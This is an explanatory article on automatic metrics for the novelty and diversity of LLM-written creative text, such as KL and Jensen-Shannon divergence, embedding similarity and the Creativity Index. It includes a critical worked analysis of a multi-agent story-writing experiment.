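# Measuring the Novelty and Diversity of Machine-Generated Text Against a Reference Corpus

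## What are novelty and diversity scores, and how is one set of them computed?

Novelty and diversity scores are numbers that researchers compute from one or more texts to estimate how unusual or varied the writing is without asking a human reader. Most recent work applies them to stories, poems and ideas from large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Human judgement is still the usual standard for creative work, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *CreativityPrism* that it is expensive, hard to replicate at scale and too slow when new models come out nearly every week. A program can score every story a model writes, and anyone can repeat the calculation, but each score measures something much narrower than what a reader responds to.

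### Novelty, diversity and creativity

Novelty is how far a text departs from a reference corpus, a collection of human-written text used for comparison, so the same text can score differently against different corpora. A story about a seal who sheds her skin and marries a fisherman would be unusual among detective novels but ordinary in a collection of Scottish folklore. In *Evaluating LLM Creativity through Long-Tail Performance*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) therefore treat the choice of reference as a setting that researchers have to state. They use the Pile, a large public collection of text for training language models, and measure a text's novelty as the share of its four-word sequences that never occur there. *GENIE* (2026) scores features such as plot and setting separately, and compares each story with stories that other language models wrote for the same prompt rather than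 with a human corpus. Scores from the two methods can't be compared with each other.

Diversity is how much the texts in a set, or the parts of one text, differ from each other. Measuring it requires no outside corpus. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) trained one of Meta's openly released Llama models on about a thousand instructions with answers, including one answer that compared time to a sandwich. They then asked the model 100 times for a metaphor about time, and 48% of the answers compared time to a river. A reader might not mind any one of those answers, but the set is monotonous.

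Hou and colleagues describe novelty as depth and diversity as breadth, and either can be high while the other is low. A model may give many distinct but conventional answers, or repeat one original answer whatever the prompt. Confusing novelty with diversity makes findings look contradictory when both can be true of the same model. For example, Wang and colleagues note that studies of novelty against web text report gains from larger models, while studies that compare a model's responses with each other report declines.

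Creativity is harder to pin down, and after decades of research psychologists and computer scientists have no agreed definition. The most common one, according to Wang and colleagues, joins novelty to quality: a creative work is uncommon and also useful, fitting or valuable. They write it as a product,

Creativity = Novelty × Quality,

so that a text with no quality has no creativity however unusual it is. Hou and colleagues give the example of random words, which would do very well on novelty and on diversity and would mean nothing. A novelty score supplies at most one factor of this product.

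### Tokens, probabilities and embeddings

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Large Language Models*, a chapter of their textbook, illustrate this with the opening "So long and thanks for", after which their example model gives *all* a probability of 0.44, *the* 0.33, *your* 0.15 and *that* 0.08. To write, a program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and repeats.

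A program can also use the same probabilities to score an existing text. It feeds the text through a language model and records, at each position, the probability the model assigned to the token that actually follows. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of that probability, so improbable tokens have high surprisal. The model that supplies the probabilities is called the scoring model, and it need not be the model that wrote the text.

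Researchers use embeddings to tell whether two passages are about similar things, which next-token probabilities do not show. An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that places a word or passage in a space of many dimensions, where similar passages lie close together. *Embeddings* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) begins with the simplest kind, which only counts how often other words occur near a given word. In its Wikipedia data, *pie* occurs near *cherry* 442 times, *data* 8 times and *computer* twice, so *cherry* becomes the vector (442, 8, 2). Counting the same three words, *digital* becomes (5, 1683, 1670) and *information* (5, 3982, 3325).

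The standard measure of closeness between two such vectors is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding entries. The denominator adjusts for the vectors' lengths, so a common word and a rare one can still match. The value is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The three counts above give 0.996 for *digital* and *information* and 0.018 for *cherry* and *information*.

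Embeddings of whole passages come from an encoder, a neural network that learns from examples how to turn text into numbers. One popular encoder, Sentence Transformers' *all-mpnet-base-v2*, represents a sentence or short paragraph as 768 numbers. It was trained on more than a billion pairs of related texts, such as a question and its answer or the titles of two duplicate questions from a web forum. In training, it had to pick out a sentence's true partner from a batch of random sentences. It therefore gives similar embeddings to texts that are related in the way those pairs were, which is probably more by subject matter than by style. By default it discards everything past the first 384 word pieces, so it cannot embed a whole novel, or even a long chapter, at once.

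Cosine similarity makes diversity easy to compute. *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs* (2026) has a model propose five research ideas from the same set of papers and measures the group's diversity as the average of one minus the cosine similarity over all ten pairs. Fortier and colleagues averaged the similarity itself. They sampled 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended questions from several instruction-tuned models, and the average similarity was above 0.7 for most questions. The same calculation gives a novelty score when a text is compared with passages from a reference corpus instead of the other texts in its group.

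### Two meanings of "base model"

Papers in this field use the term "base model" in two ways. For Jurafsky and Martin, it means a language model that has learned only to predict words and has not yet had instruction tuning, which is further training on instructions and suitable responses so that the model answers questions and follows requests. West and Potts (2025) use the term in the same way in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, which compares the base version of Llama 3.1 with versions that had gone through instruction tuning or further stages of training. When asked for a random whole number from 0 to 10, the further-trained versions strongly favoured 7, while the base model came much closer to an even spread. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base model's poems the most original, and the further training seemed to make poems more pleasant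 but less original.

Elsewhere, "base model" means whatever language model underlies a larger writing system. Li, Song and colleagues (2026) write of "different base models" in this sense in *LLM Review*, and every model they test is instruction-tuned. A reader who applied West and Potts's finding to those models would get the finding backwards. It is clearer to call West and Potts's base models "pretrained-only models" and keep "base model" for the model underlying a system.

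### The *LLM Review* experiment

Li and colleagues tested whether several copies of a language model write more creative stories when they criticise each other's drafts. Their experiment is a convenient example because they applied four different scores to the same stories.

The prompts come from SciFi-100, a set of 100 science fiction prompts that Li and colleagues built for the purpose. They listed ten aspects of creative writing, including strong voice, pacing and effective dialogue, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o generate twenty prompts for each. They then selected and revised ten per aspect by hand. One prompt is for a story in the voice of a starship mechanic who discovers a hidden compartment on a long voyage. The model must answer each prompt with a story of about 300 words.

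The reference corpus is SFGram, a dataset of 1,003 classic science fiction novels, which Li and colleagues split into chunks of about 250 words for the encoder. Novelty in this experiment therefore means distance from those novels. A story could be distant partly just because it uses present-day vocabulary, or because it is a 300-word sketch rather than an excerpt from a novel.

Li and colleagues compare five ways of organising the writing. In the simplest, a single agent receives the prompt once and writes one story. The other four use several agents, meaning separate runs of the same model with their own instructions, and go through three rounds. In LLM Teacher, one agent gives advice and criticism to student agents, which then revise. In LLM Debate, agents propose drafts, challenge each other's logic and originality, and refine their work. Other researchers first devised the debate method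 to improve factual accuracy and reasoning. In LLM Discussion, agents read each other's drafts in progress and update their own.

LLM Review, the method that Li and colleagues propose, restricts what the agents see. Three agents, with fixed personas such as "Humanistic Writer" and "Ecological Writer", each write a draft alone. Each then comments on its peers' drafts, for instance on their originality or the depth of their characters. Finally, each agent revises its own draft using the comments it received, without seeing the others' revisions. The method draws on research on brainstorming, which found that groups often produce fewer and less original ideas than people working alone. Li and colleagues expect agents that keep reading each other's latest drafts to drift towards the same phrases and themes. LLM Review uses about nine times as much computation as a single agent.

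Four automatic scores then apply to the finished stories:

- Surprisal measures how improbable the story's tokens are, on average, under a language model's probabilities.
- KL divergence measures how much the story's word frequencies differ from those of the novels.
- One minus cosine similarity measures how far the story lies from the most similar passage in the novels.
- Embedding volume gain measures how much the region that the novels' passages occupy in embedding space grows when the story joins them.

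On all four measures, a larger value means a greater departure. Li and colleagues classify surprisal as a measure of diversity, because it doesn't use a reference corpus, and the other three as measures of novelty. None of the four compares one generated story with another, so every score could be high even if three agents all wrote the same very strange story. This is an odd gap, since Li and colleagues' main worry is that agents converge.

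The main comparison uses Llama-3.2-3B, a small instruction-tuned model with about three billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in the network). The averages were as follows.

| Method | Surprisal | KL divergence | 1 − cosine similarity | Volume gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 0.476 | 2.233 | 0.345 | 0.0138 |
| LLM Teacher | 0.509 | 2.356 | 0.393 | 0.0160 |
| LLM Debate | 0.540 | 2.501 | 0.424 | 0.0175 |
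| LLM Discussion | 0.584 | 2.597 | 0.435 | 0.0208 |
| LLM Review | 0.573 | 2.638 | 0.441 | 0.0211 |

Every score is higher for LLM Review than for a single agent. Surprisal rose from 0.476 to 0.573. If the logarithm is natural, this means the typical probability of a token fell from about 0.62 to about 0.56. KL divergence rose from 2.233 to 2.638, and the distance to the closest passage from 0.345 to 0.441. Volume gain rose by about half, from 0.0138 to 0.0211, while surprisal rose by roughly a fifth. The larger percentage increase in volume gain doesn't mean a larger increase in novelty, because the scores have different units and a 10% increase in one has no fixed equivalent in another.

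Li and colleagues describe the ordering of the methods as consistent, with LLM Review first and LLM Discussion second. This is true of the three scores that use the corpus, which rank all five methods in the same order, but LLM Discussion has the highest surprisal, at 0.584. The gap of 0.011 is too small to rely on, because the paper reports a spread of about 0.3 around each of the two averages. Even if that spread is the standard deviation over 100 stories, each average is uncertain by about 0.03.

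The comparison with LLM Discussion is a more direct test of blind review. LLM Discussion lets agents read each other's evolving drafts, which Li and colleagues blame for convergence. Yet it achieves about 90% of LLM Review's improvement over a single agent in KL divergence, and about 95% in the two embedding scores. Hiding the revisions can account for only the small remainder. Most of the improvement must come from something the two methods share, possibly revision itself. The single agent writes once, while agents in both methods revise their stories over three rounds, in LLM Review with comments that ask for originality. A single agent that revised its own draft three times would help show how much of the improvement comes from revision alone, but it is not among the five methods.

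A higher score also doesn't show that the stories are better. Li and colleagues warn that a larger deviation "may sometimes reflect increased randomness rather than better creative writing", so alongside the four scores they consider grades from GPT-4o, which rated each story from 0 to 5 on five aspects such as world-building and the logic of the speculative elements. LLM Review's averages were between 3.96 and 4.04, and the single agent's were between 3.40 and 3.63. If GPT-4o can recognise randomness, then randomness alone is unlikely to explain the higher novelty scores in this experiment. *GENIE* discards stories below a coherence threshold before measuring anything, because completely incoherent stories can have artificially high novelty.

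Factors other than originality and randomness can also affect such scores. *One Model, Many Modes* (2026), a paper on prompting models for creative work, warns that scores based on word sequences can reward new wording without new ideas, and that text length may affect them. Li and colleagues request about 300 words under every method, but a story could easily end up longer after three rounds of suggestions for richer worlds and deeper characters than if it were written in a single pass.

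## What does KL divergence say about word choice?

KL divergence, short for Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. To apply it to writing, a program counts how often each word occurs in the generated text and in the reference corpus, then divides each count by the total number of words. The result is two distributions, p for the generated text and q for the corpus. If 3 of a story's 300 words are *ship*, then p(ship) is 0.01. The divergence of the story from the corpus is

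D(p‖q) = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)]

where the sum runs over every word w in the vocabulary. The ratio p(w)/q(w) is how many times more often the story uses a word than the corpus does. Its logarithm is positive for words that the story overuses and negative for words that it underuses. Multiplying by p(w) gives the most weight to the words that make up most of the story. The total is never negative, and it is zero only if every word is equally frequent in both.

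KL divergence is in bits when the logarithm is base 2 and in nats when it is natural. One nat is about 1.44 bits, so a score of 2.2 nats is the same as a score of about 3.2 bits. This matters when comparing papers that report scores without units.

### A four-word example

Suppose a language has only the words *the*, *ship*, *captain* and *algorithm*, and a story uses *ship* and *captain* half as often as the corpus does but *algorithm* sixteen times as often. The words contribute to the KL divergence as follows, in bits.

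| Word | Story (p) | Corpus (q) | Contribution to D(p‖q) | Contribution to D(q‖p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *the* | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| *ship* | 0.10 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.20 |
| *captain* | 0.05 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.10 |
| *algorithm* | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.64 | −0.04 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.26 |

For *algorithm*, the ratio is 16 and its base-2 logarithm is 4, so the contribution is 0.16 × 4 = 0.64. The two underused words together lower the total by only 0.15, since they make up little of the story.

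The last column gives D(q‖p), which puts the corpus first and weights each word by its corpus frequency. The sixteenfold overuse of *algorithm* hardly counts because the word makes up 1% of the corpus, and nearly all of the divergence comes from the underuse of *ship* and *captain*. So D(p‖q) is large when a text overuses words that are rare in the corpus, while D(q‖p) is large when it underuses words that are common there. D(p‖q) is closer to what people mean by novelty. It is also the only practical choice for short texts, because a 300-word story omits almost the entire vocabulary of a thousand novels, which would make D(q‖p) extremely large whatever the story was about.

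### Jensen-Shannon divergence

Jensen-Shannon divergence removes the choice of direction. It compares both distributions with their average, m = (p + q)/2, and takes the mean of the two results:

JSD(p, q) = ½ D(p‖m) + ½ D(q‖m)

In the four-word example, the Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.076 bits, whichever text comes first. It can't exceed 1 bit, because no word is more than twice as frequent in p or q as it is in their average, and it reaches 1 only when the texts have no word in common. Gerlach, Font-Clos and Altmann (2016), in *Similarity of Symbol Frequency Distributions with Heavy Tails*, interpret it as the average amount of information that a word picked at random from one of the two texts gives about which text it came from.

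Each word's contribution is also never negative, unlike in KL divergence, so a researcher can list the words responsible for a score. In the example, *algorithm* accounts for about three quarters of the total. This list is worth printing beside any novelty score because it would show whether a high value came from unusual vocabulary or from the main character's name.

Some researchers weight the two texts by length instead of equally, but Lu, Henchion and Mac Namee (2020) advise against this in *Diverging Divergences*. They compared sports and education articles from the *New York Times* after shrinking the sports collection to about a ninth of the size of the education collection. With length weighting, 21 of the 30 most divergent words were sports words, and the pattern reversed when they shrank the education collection instead. With equal weights, the list stayed the same. The problem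 would be far worse when comparing one story with a library of novels, because the average m would be almost identical to the library and the weighted divergence would be close to zero, however unusual the story was.

### Words that never occur in the corpus

Invented names, which are common in science fiction, can make KL divergence infinite. If a story contains a word that the corpus lacks, q(w) is zero, so the ratio p(w)/q(w) and the score are both infinite. Lu and colleagues list this among the measure's drawbacks. A word that the corpus contains and the story doesn't adds nothing to D(p‖q), because its weight p(w) is zero. Jensen-Shannon divergence avoids the problem because the average m is positive for every word that occurs in either text.

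The usual remedy for KL divergence is additive smoothing, which adds a small constant a to the count of every word in the vocabulary:

q(w) = (count of w + a) / (N + aV)

Here N is the number of words in the corpus and V is the number of words in the vocabulary, including those that occur only in the generated text. A word that is absent from the corpus now has a small probability instead of zero.

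The choice of the constant a affects the score. Suppose the corpus has 80 million words, about a thousand novels' worth, and a vocabulary of 100,000. If a 300-word story mentions an invented name three times, the name contributes about 0.20 bits when a is 1 and about 0.26 bits when a is 0.01. A researcher could instead drop unseen words before counting, but then neither the name nor any other invented word would contribute to the score.

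Smoothing the corpus has little effect on the rest of the calculation, since it adds only 100,000 counts to 80 million. Smoothing a 300-word story adds the same 100,000 counts, one for each vocabulary word, so the story's own words supply only 0.3% of the total. If the story used *the* 15 times, smoothing would reduce the word's frequency from 5% to about 0.016% (16 in 100,300). Any two 300-word stories, even two with no words in common, would then share at least 99.7% of their probability. The score would mostly measure how far the corpus is from a distribution in which every word is equally common.

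This mistake is easy to make because a program may well apply the same counting function to both texts. It can easily be avoided by leaving p unsmoothed, since calculating D(p‖q) doesn't require smoothing it. Even with smoothing, a constant of 0.001 instead of 1 would leave the story's own words with 75% of the probability.

### Why short texts score higher

A short text gets a high KL divergence even when there is nothing unusual about it, because it has too few words to match the corpus's word frequencies. Suppose a corpus has eight equally common words, and a two-word "story" is drawn from it at random. If the two words differ, each has a frequency of ½ in the story and ⅛ in the corpus, so the divergence is 2 bits. If they are the same, it is 3 bits. The average over many such stories is 2.125 bits, even though every story is drawn from the corpus.

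The same thing happens with real vocabulary. If a word that makes up a millionth of the corpus appears even once in a 300-word story, it makes up at least 1/300 of the story. That is more than three thousand times its frequency in the corpus, so the story seems to overuse it. Every ordinary passage contains some rare words, and each adds to the score.

The size of the effect follows from entropy, which measures how widely a distribution spreads over its vocabulary:

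H(q) = −Σ q(w) log q(w)

Eight equally common words have an entropy of 3 bits. The entropy is lower if a few words dominate. Splitting the logarithm in the definition of KL divergence gives

D(p‖q) = −Σ p(w) log q(w) − H(p)

where the first term is the cross-entropy, a close relative of surprisal. Now let the text be n words drawn at random from q itself. On average, each word's frequency in the sample equals its frequency in the corpus, so the first term averages H(q). The expected divergence is therefore

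E[D(p‖q)] = H(q) − E[H(p)]

A text of n words contains at most n different words, so its entropy can't exceed log n. For text with no novelty, the expected divergence is therefore at least H(q) − log n, as long as p is unsmoothed.

An estimate for English requires the entropy of a large collection of English books. *From Boltzmann to Zipf through Shannon and Jaynes* (Corral and García del Muro, 2019) reports 10.27 bits for more than 40,000 English books from Project Gutenberg, an online library of out-of-copyright works. The books total about two billion words and include non-fiction as well as novels. For 300 words, log n is 8.23 bits, which gives the following floors. The German row uses the 1947–2017 archive of the news magazine *Der Spiegel*, which contains about 237 million words.

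| Corpus | Entropy (bits) | Floor at 300 words (bits) | Floor at 300 words (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English books, all words | 10.27 | 2.04 | 1.41 |
| English books, frequent words only | 9.45 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| *Der Spiegel* | 12.28 | 4.05 | 2.81 |

German writes many compounds as single words, which probably explains part of the higher figure. For the middle row, Corral and García del Muro removed words with fewer than 10,000 occurrences, Roman numerals, and anything containing characters other than the letters a to z. This cut the vocabulary from about 2.3 million different words to 11,042 but kept 93% of the running text. The floor fell by 0.82 bits, so a routine decision about which words to count can change the score considerably.

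The true averages are higher than these floors because real passages repeat words. If a 300-word sample contains 170 different words, its entropy is at most log 170, or 7.41 bits, and the floor for English rises from 2.04 to 2.86 bits (1.98 nats).

### The scores in the *LLM Review* experiment

The floor matters for the KL scores of Li and colleagues' 300-word stories, 2.233 for the single agent and 2.638 for LLM Review. How much of these scores is due to length depends on the base of the logarithm, the smoothing, and whether the program scores each story separately or pools all 100 into one text. Several combinations of these choices fit the reported averages, so the averages alone don't show which one was used.

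Suppose the program uses natural logarithms, scores each story separately and leaves p unsmoothed, and the novels in the corpus have the same entropy as the Gutenberg books. Then words drawn at random from the novels would score at least 1.41, and nearly 2 with a realistic amount of repetition, so most of the single agent's 2.233 would have nothing to do with novelty. The novels' entropy is probably somewhat lower than Gutenberg's, which would lower the minimum a little, because measured entropy rises with the amount of text. *Entropy and type-token ratio in gigaword corpora* (2024) tracks this rise up to 1.8 billion words.

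The published spread around the single agent's average is only 0.012. This would be surprisingly small for the scores of individual stories, because one invented name can change a 300-word story's score by 0.2 bits. The 0.012 could be the spread between repeated runs, or a result of pooling or heavy smoothing.

The comparison between methods is more reliable than the absolute values, provided that the stories are equally long, because a floor that is the same for both methods cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. If the lengths differed, the floors would not cancel. If revision made the LLM Review stories longer, the extra length would lower their KL divergence, and the measured gain of 0.405 would understate the real difference in word choice. For length alone to produce that gain in nats, the LLM Review stories would have to be at least a third shorter than the single agent's.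 That seems unlikely because the requested length was the same, and average word counts for the two methods would show whether it happened.

Pooling stories lowers the floor and also changes what the divergence measures. A hundred stories contain about 30,000 words, and log₂ 30,000 is 14.87 bits, which is more than the entropy of any corpus in the table. The formula therefore gives a floor below zero, which places no constraint on the divergence. Some bias remains, but it is much smaller than for a single story.

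A pooled score can also hide differences between stories. If one story is full of submarines and another is full of deserts, each may be far from the corpus while the two together are close to it. For stories of equal length, the average of the separate scores equals the pooled score plus the stories' average divergence from the pool. The last term measures diversity, not novelty. A method could therefore raise its average KL score by making its stories more different from one another, without moving its overall vocabulary further from the novels.

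### Why more text helps so slowly

In many statistical problems, the bias of an estimate halves when the sample doubles. The bias shrinks more slowly for estimates based on word frequencies because of Zipf's law, which says that a word's frequency falls off roughly as a power of its rank. A few words are extremely common and a great many hardly ever occur, so new rare words keep turning up however much text a researcher collects.

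Gerlach and colleagues worked out how the bias in estimates of entropy and Jensen-Shannon divergence depends on sample size, and they expect KL divergence to behave the same way. If word frequency falls as rank to the power −γ, the bias shrinks in proportion to N^(−1 + 1/γ) for a sample of N words. With γ = 1.77, the value they use for English, doubling the text removes only about a quarter of the bias, and halving the bias takes about five times as much text.

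They also tested this by drawing two samples from the same distribution, so the true divergence was zero. With about 100,000 words in each sample and real English word frequencies, the measured Jensen-Shannon divergence was still around 10% of its maximum. With a distribution that has no long tail, it was around 0.1%. Even for whole years of Google's book collection, with about a billion words each, they found that roughly 10% of the measured divergence between years came from sample size.

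The *Der Spiegel* archive shows how misleading this can be. The Jensen-Shannon divergence between consecutive months' articles falls over the decades, which could be misread as the magazine's language changing more slowly. Shuffling the articles across the 70 years, while keeping each month's number of words, produces a very similar fall. Since shuffling destroys any real historical trend, the decline must come largely from changes in the amount of text per month.

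### Corrections for length

Better formulas for estimating entropy only partly correct the bias. Gerlach and colleagues compared three of them with the plain calculation. The three formulas reduced the bias, but in general it shrank no faster with more text.

Another option is to give common words more weight. Gerlach and colleagues use a family of Jensen-Shannon divergences with a parameter α. If one text replaces a word of frequency p with a new word, the divergence increases by an amount proportional to p^α. The ordinary divergence has α = 1, so a word ten times as common counts ten times as much. With α = 2 it counts a hundred times as much, rare words contribute almost nothing, and the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Gerlach and colleagues recommend α = 2 as a pragmatic choice for measuring language change.

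It is probably a poor choice for measuring creative writing. In *Der Spiegel*, 27 very common words account for more than 92% of the entropy at α = 2. Such a score depends on how often a writer uses words such as *and* and *the*, and hardly at all on what the story is about.

Rare words also appear to carry useful information. In *Quantifying the Dissimilarity of Texts*, Shade and Altmann (2023) tested how well different measures recognise books by the same author, on the same subject or from the same period. Using 13,524 English books from Project Gutenberg, they checked how often a pair from the same group came out as more similar than a pair from different groups. Guessing would be right half the time. For authors, the ordinary Jensen-Shannon divergence was right 83% of the time, and a version with α = 0.65 was right 87% of the time. The best values for all three tasks lay between 0.6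 and 0.8, which give rare words more weight than usual and are far from the setting that is most stable in small samples.

The simplest correction is to compare texts of the same length, but the method of shortening them matters. In the *Der Spiegel* archive, with the articles shuffled and punctuation marks counted as words, the rank correlation between a month's amount of text and its divergence from the previous month is −0.91. Drawing an equal number of words at random from each month only weakens the correlation to −0.69. Taking the same number of consecutive words from the start of each month brings it to 0.05, which practically removes the effect of length. A likely reason is that words drawn at random from a long month come from more articles, and hence more topics, than words drawn at random from a short one. Taking consecutive words discarded over 85% of the longest month's text,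 but it would discard little from stories of about 300 words.

Equal lengths make two sets of stories comparable, but they don't show how much of a score is novelty. Judging that requires a human baseline, the score that human writing gets under the same procedure. A researcher would leave some of the novels out of the corpus, cut unbroken passages from them to the same length as the generated stories, and score them with the same vocabulary, smoothing and logarithm. If human passages averaged 2.1 and generated stories averaged 2.2, the generated stories would diverge from the corpus only slightly more than human writing does. Gerlach and colleagues use a similar comparison, with random samples in place of real passages. Real passages make a better baseline because they repeat names and stay on one topic, as stories do, unlike random words from a thousand novels.

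Unequal lengths are less of a problem for long texts. When Shade and Altmann fixed the shorter text at 10,000 words and lengthened the other, the accuracy of Jensen-Shannon divergence hardly changed. This is reassuring for books but not for 300-word stories. Accuracy here also means telling pairs apart, which can remain just as accurate when a bias raises all the scores together. On texts of 10 to 1,000 words, embeddings recognised authors and subjects better than word frequencies did, and Shade and Altmann suggest that texts this short don't represent a writer's vocabulary well enough.

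### What word frequencies leave out

KL divergence depends only on how many times each word occurs, so shuffling a story's words at random doesn't change its score. "The robot feared the captain" and "the captain feared the robot" get the same score, as do a well-built plot and the same sentences in a senseless order. Shuffled text is therefore a useful test for any claim that the score measures creativity.

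Different senses of a word also share a single count. A story that uses *charge* to mean an electrical quantity matches a corpus where it usually means an attack on horseback. Much inventive writing uses common words in new ways, but a metaphor made of common words adds nothing to the score. An original story in plain language may well score lower than a conventional one that repeats a rare word such as *nanobots*.

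Paraphrase, by contrast, can raise the KL divergence without adding an idea. Someone could copy a scene from one of the novels and just replace *rocket* with *spacecraft* and *wireless* with *comms*. Shade and Altmann note that embeddings can recognise such synonyms while word counts can't, and embeddings did better at sorting whole books by subject. At sorting by author, the best version of Jensen-Shannon divergence did slightly better than embeddings, 87% to 86%. Word frequencies seem to reveal a good deal about a writer's habits, at least over the length of a book, and less about whether anyone has told the story before.

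## How close is the text to its nearest match in the corpus?

A nearest-match score is based on whatever in the corpus most resembles the text, in exact wording or in meaning, and a close match lowers the text's novelty. KL divergence doesn't depend on whether any one page of the corpus resembles the text, so a 300-word passage copied from one of the reference novels could score about the same as a new passage in the same style.

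### New word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that occur nowhere in the corpus:

novelty(x, n) = (n-grams of x that are absent from the corpus) / (n-grams of x)

A 300-word story contains 297 four-word sequences. If 178 of them are absent from the corpus, the story's 4-gram novelty is 0.60. The score depends heavily on the sequence length, n, because most two-word sequences in a story have occurred somewhere before, while most ten-word sequences haven't.

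Unlike KL divergence, n-gram novelty depends on word order, but it doesn't measure whether the text makes sense. Shuffling a story's words would push the score towards 1, because the resulting sequences, such as "of the robot captain and", are unlikely to appear in the corpus.

*How Much Do Language Models Copy From Their Training Data?* (McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues, 2023) introduced RAVEN, a set of analyses that was an early use of n-gram novelty on neural language models. It compared the output of four models, including OpenAI's GPT-2, with each model's training text, and used human writing from each model's test set as a baseline. The generated text was substantially less novel than the human text in local structure, such as the link between two grammatically related words, but at least as novel in larger structures, such as the overall shape of a sentence. The models also sometimes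 copied long passages from the training text, some of more than 1,000 words. An average over many texts can hide a few long copies, so the longest match is worth reporting alongside it.

In their October 2026 long-tail study, Wang and colleagues measure n-gram novelty by directly counting four-word sequences in the Pile. They chose counts over a language model's probabilities because those probabilities also depend on how well the model has learned each part of the corpus. For each prompt, they average the novelty of the answers from 26 models, multiply that average by the novelty of the prompt's own wording, and take the square root. The result measures how unusual a prompt and its typical answers are. Researchers can use it to pick out the unusual part of an existing test, but not to rank the models.

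Wang and colleagues also measured novelty and quality separately for several methods meant to make models more creative. One method doubled the temperature, which makes improbable tokens more likely. Averaged over four models and several tests, novelty rose from 0.447 to 0.610 while quality fell from 0.506 to 0.222. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2026) avoids rewarding novel but low-quality text by taking the harmonic mean of n-gram novelty and a quality score, which is low if either is low. A text with a novelty of 0.9 and a quality of 0.1 would score 0.18.

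### The Creativity Index

N-gram novelty requires a single value of n. The Creativity Index, from Lu, Sclar and colleagues (2024), in *AI as Humanity's Salieri*, combines several. It measures how much of a text someone could assemble from snippets of existing writing, and it starts from a quantity called L-uniqueness. This is the share of the text's words that don't belong to any matching sequence of L or more words:

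uniq(x, L) = (1/|x|) Σₖ 1{no n-gram of x with n ≥ L that contains word k occurs in the corpus}

Here |x| is the number of words in the text, and the expression 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in the braces holds for word k and 0 otherwise. The Creativity Index is the sum of L-uniqueness over a range of lengths:

Creativity Index = uniq(x, L) + uniq(x, L + 1) + uniq(x, L + 2) + …

This example sentence has 20 words: "At the end of the day the old robot carefully folded its long shadow and put it in a drawer." In this example, the corpus contains "at the end of the day" and "put it in a drawer", but no other sequence of five or more words from the sentence. For L = 5, the two phrases cover 11 words, so 9 of the 20 are unique and the L-uniqueness is 0.45. For L = 6, only the first phrase is long enough to count, so the L-uniqueness is 0.70. For L = 7, nothing matches, so the L-uniqueness is 1.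 The sum over the three lengths is 2.15 and the average is 0.72.

The same sentence has a 5-gram novelty of 0.81, because 13 of its 16 five-word sequences are new. This differs from its L-uniqueness at the same length because most of the new sequences include a few words from one of the stock phrases. N-gram novelty counts such a sequence as new, while L-uniqueness still counts those words as reused.

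L-uniqueness never falls as L grows, and it stays at 1 once L exceeds the longest match. The sum over L would therefore grow forever without an upper limit, so a researcher has to choose both a minimum and a maximum L.

Looking up every sequence of five or more words in a 300-word story would take 43,956 searches. DJ Search, a program by Lu, Sclar and colleagues, needs at most 600. It finds the longest match starting at each word in turn. Any sequence that occurs in the corpus also occurs there without its first word, so the program can skip looking up the shorter sequence.

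DJ Search can also accept near-verbatim matches, which it finds using Word Mover's Distance. This is how far the words of one sequence would have to move through a space of word embeddings to become the words of another. *Ship* and *vessel* are close together in that space, so a light paraphrase that replaces one with the other still counts as a match. To save time, the program looks for these matches only in the documents most similar to the text.

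Lu, Sclar and colleagues found that human writing had a higher Creativity Index than the average language model in every genre they tested. Their corpus was RedPajama, a collection of 900 million web documents. When only exact matches counted, the human index was 52% higher for novels, 31% higher for poems and 115% higher for speeches. The difference for novels rose to 103% when near-verbatim matches counted too, which suggests that some of the models' apparently new wording was close paraphrase.

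These comparisons depend on what the corpus includes. A published novel would score zero against a corpus that contains it, so Lu, Sclar and colleagues removed every document that copied or quoted the human text under test. Conversely, if a model trained on text that the corpus lacks, anything it copied from that text looks new. GPT-4's training data ran two years past RedPajama's, so they compared GPT-4 with human authors using a substitute corpus written by three other language models. Human novels scored 30% higher, but that result is hard to interpret as novelty. A text scores high against such a corpus for not sounding like a language model, which gives human authors an advantage.

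### How the range of lengths changes the gap

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Creativity Evaluation*, tested how much the Creativity Index depends on the range of L. They used exact matches and averaged L-uniqueness over the range instead of summing it. The texts included 150 film plots by people and 150 by language models, and the corpora were samples from the Pile and Dolma, another public collection of training text.

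| Range of L | Pile: human | Pile: model | Gap | Dolma: human | Dolma: model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 only | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 0.48 | 0.26 | 0.22 |
| 5 to 7 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.19 |
| 5 to 9 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.07 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 5 to 11 | 0.92 | 0.87 | 0.05 | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.09 |

The gap falls by about half when the range of lengths widens from 5–7 to 5–11. With the Dolma sample, the human plots score 85% higher than the models' plots at a length of 5, but only 12% higher over the range 5–11. A claim that human writing is "50% more creative" on this index therefore means little without the range used to calculate it.

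Much of the narrowing comes from averaging. Few sequences of nine or more words match anything, so both kinds of plot score close to 1 at those lengths, and including them in the average shrinks the gap seen at shorter lengths. Multiplying each Dolma gap by the number of lengths in its range gives the total gap across those lengths, which grows from 0.22 to 0.57 and then levels off at about 0.65. Nearly all of the difference between the human and the model plots is therefore in sequences of five to seven words. Reporting L-uniqueness separately at each length would show this directly.

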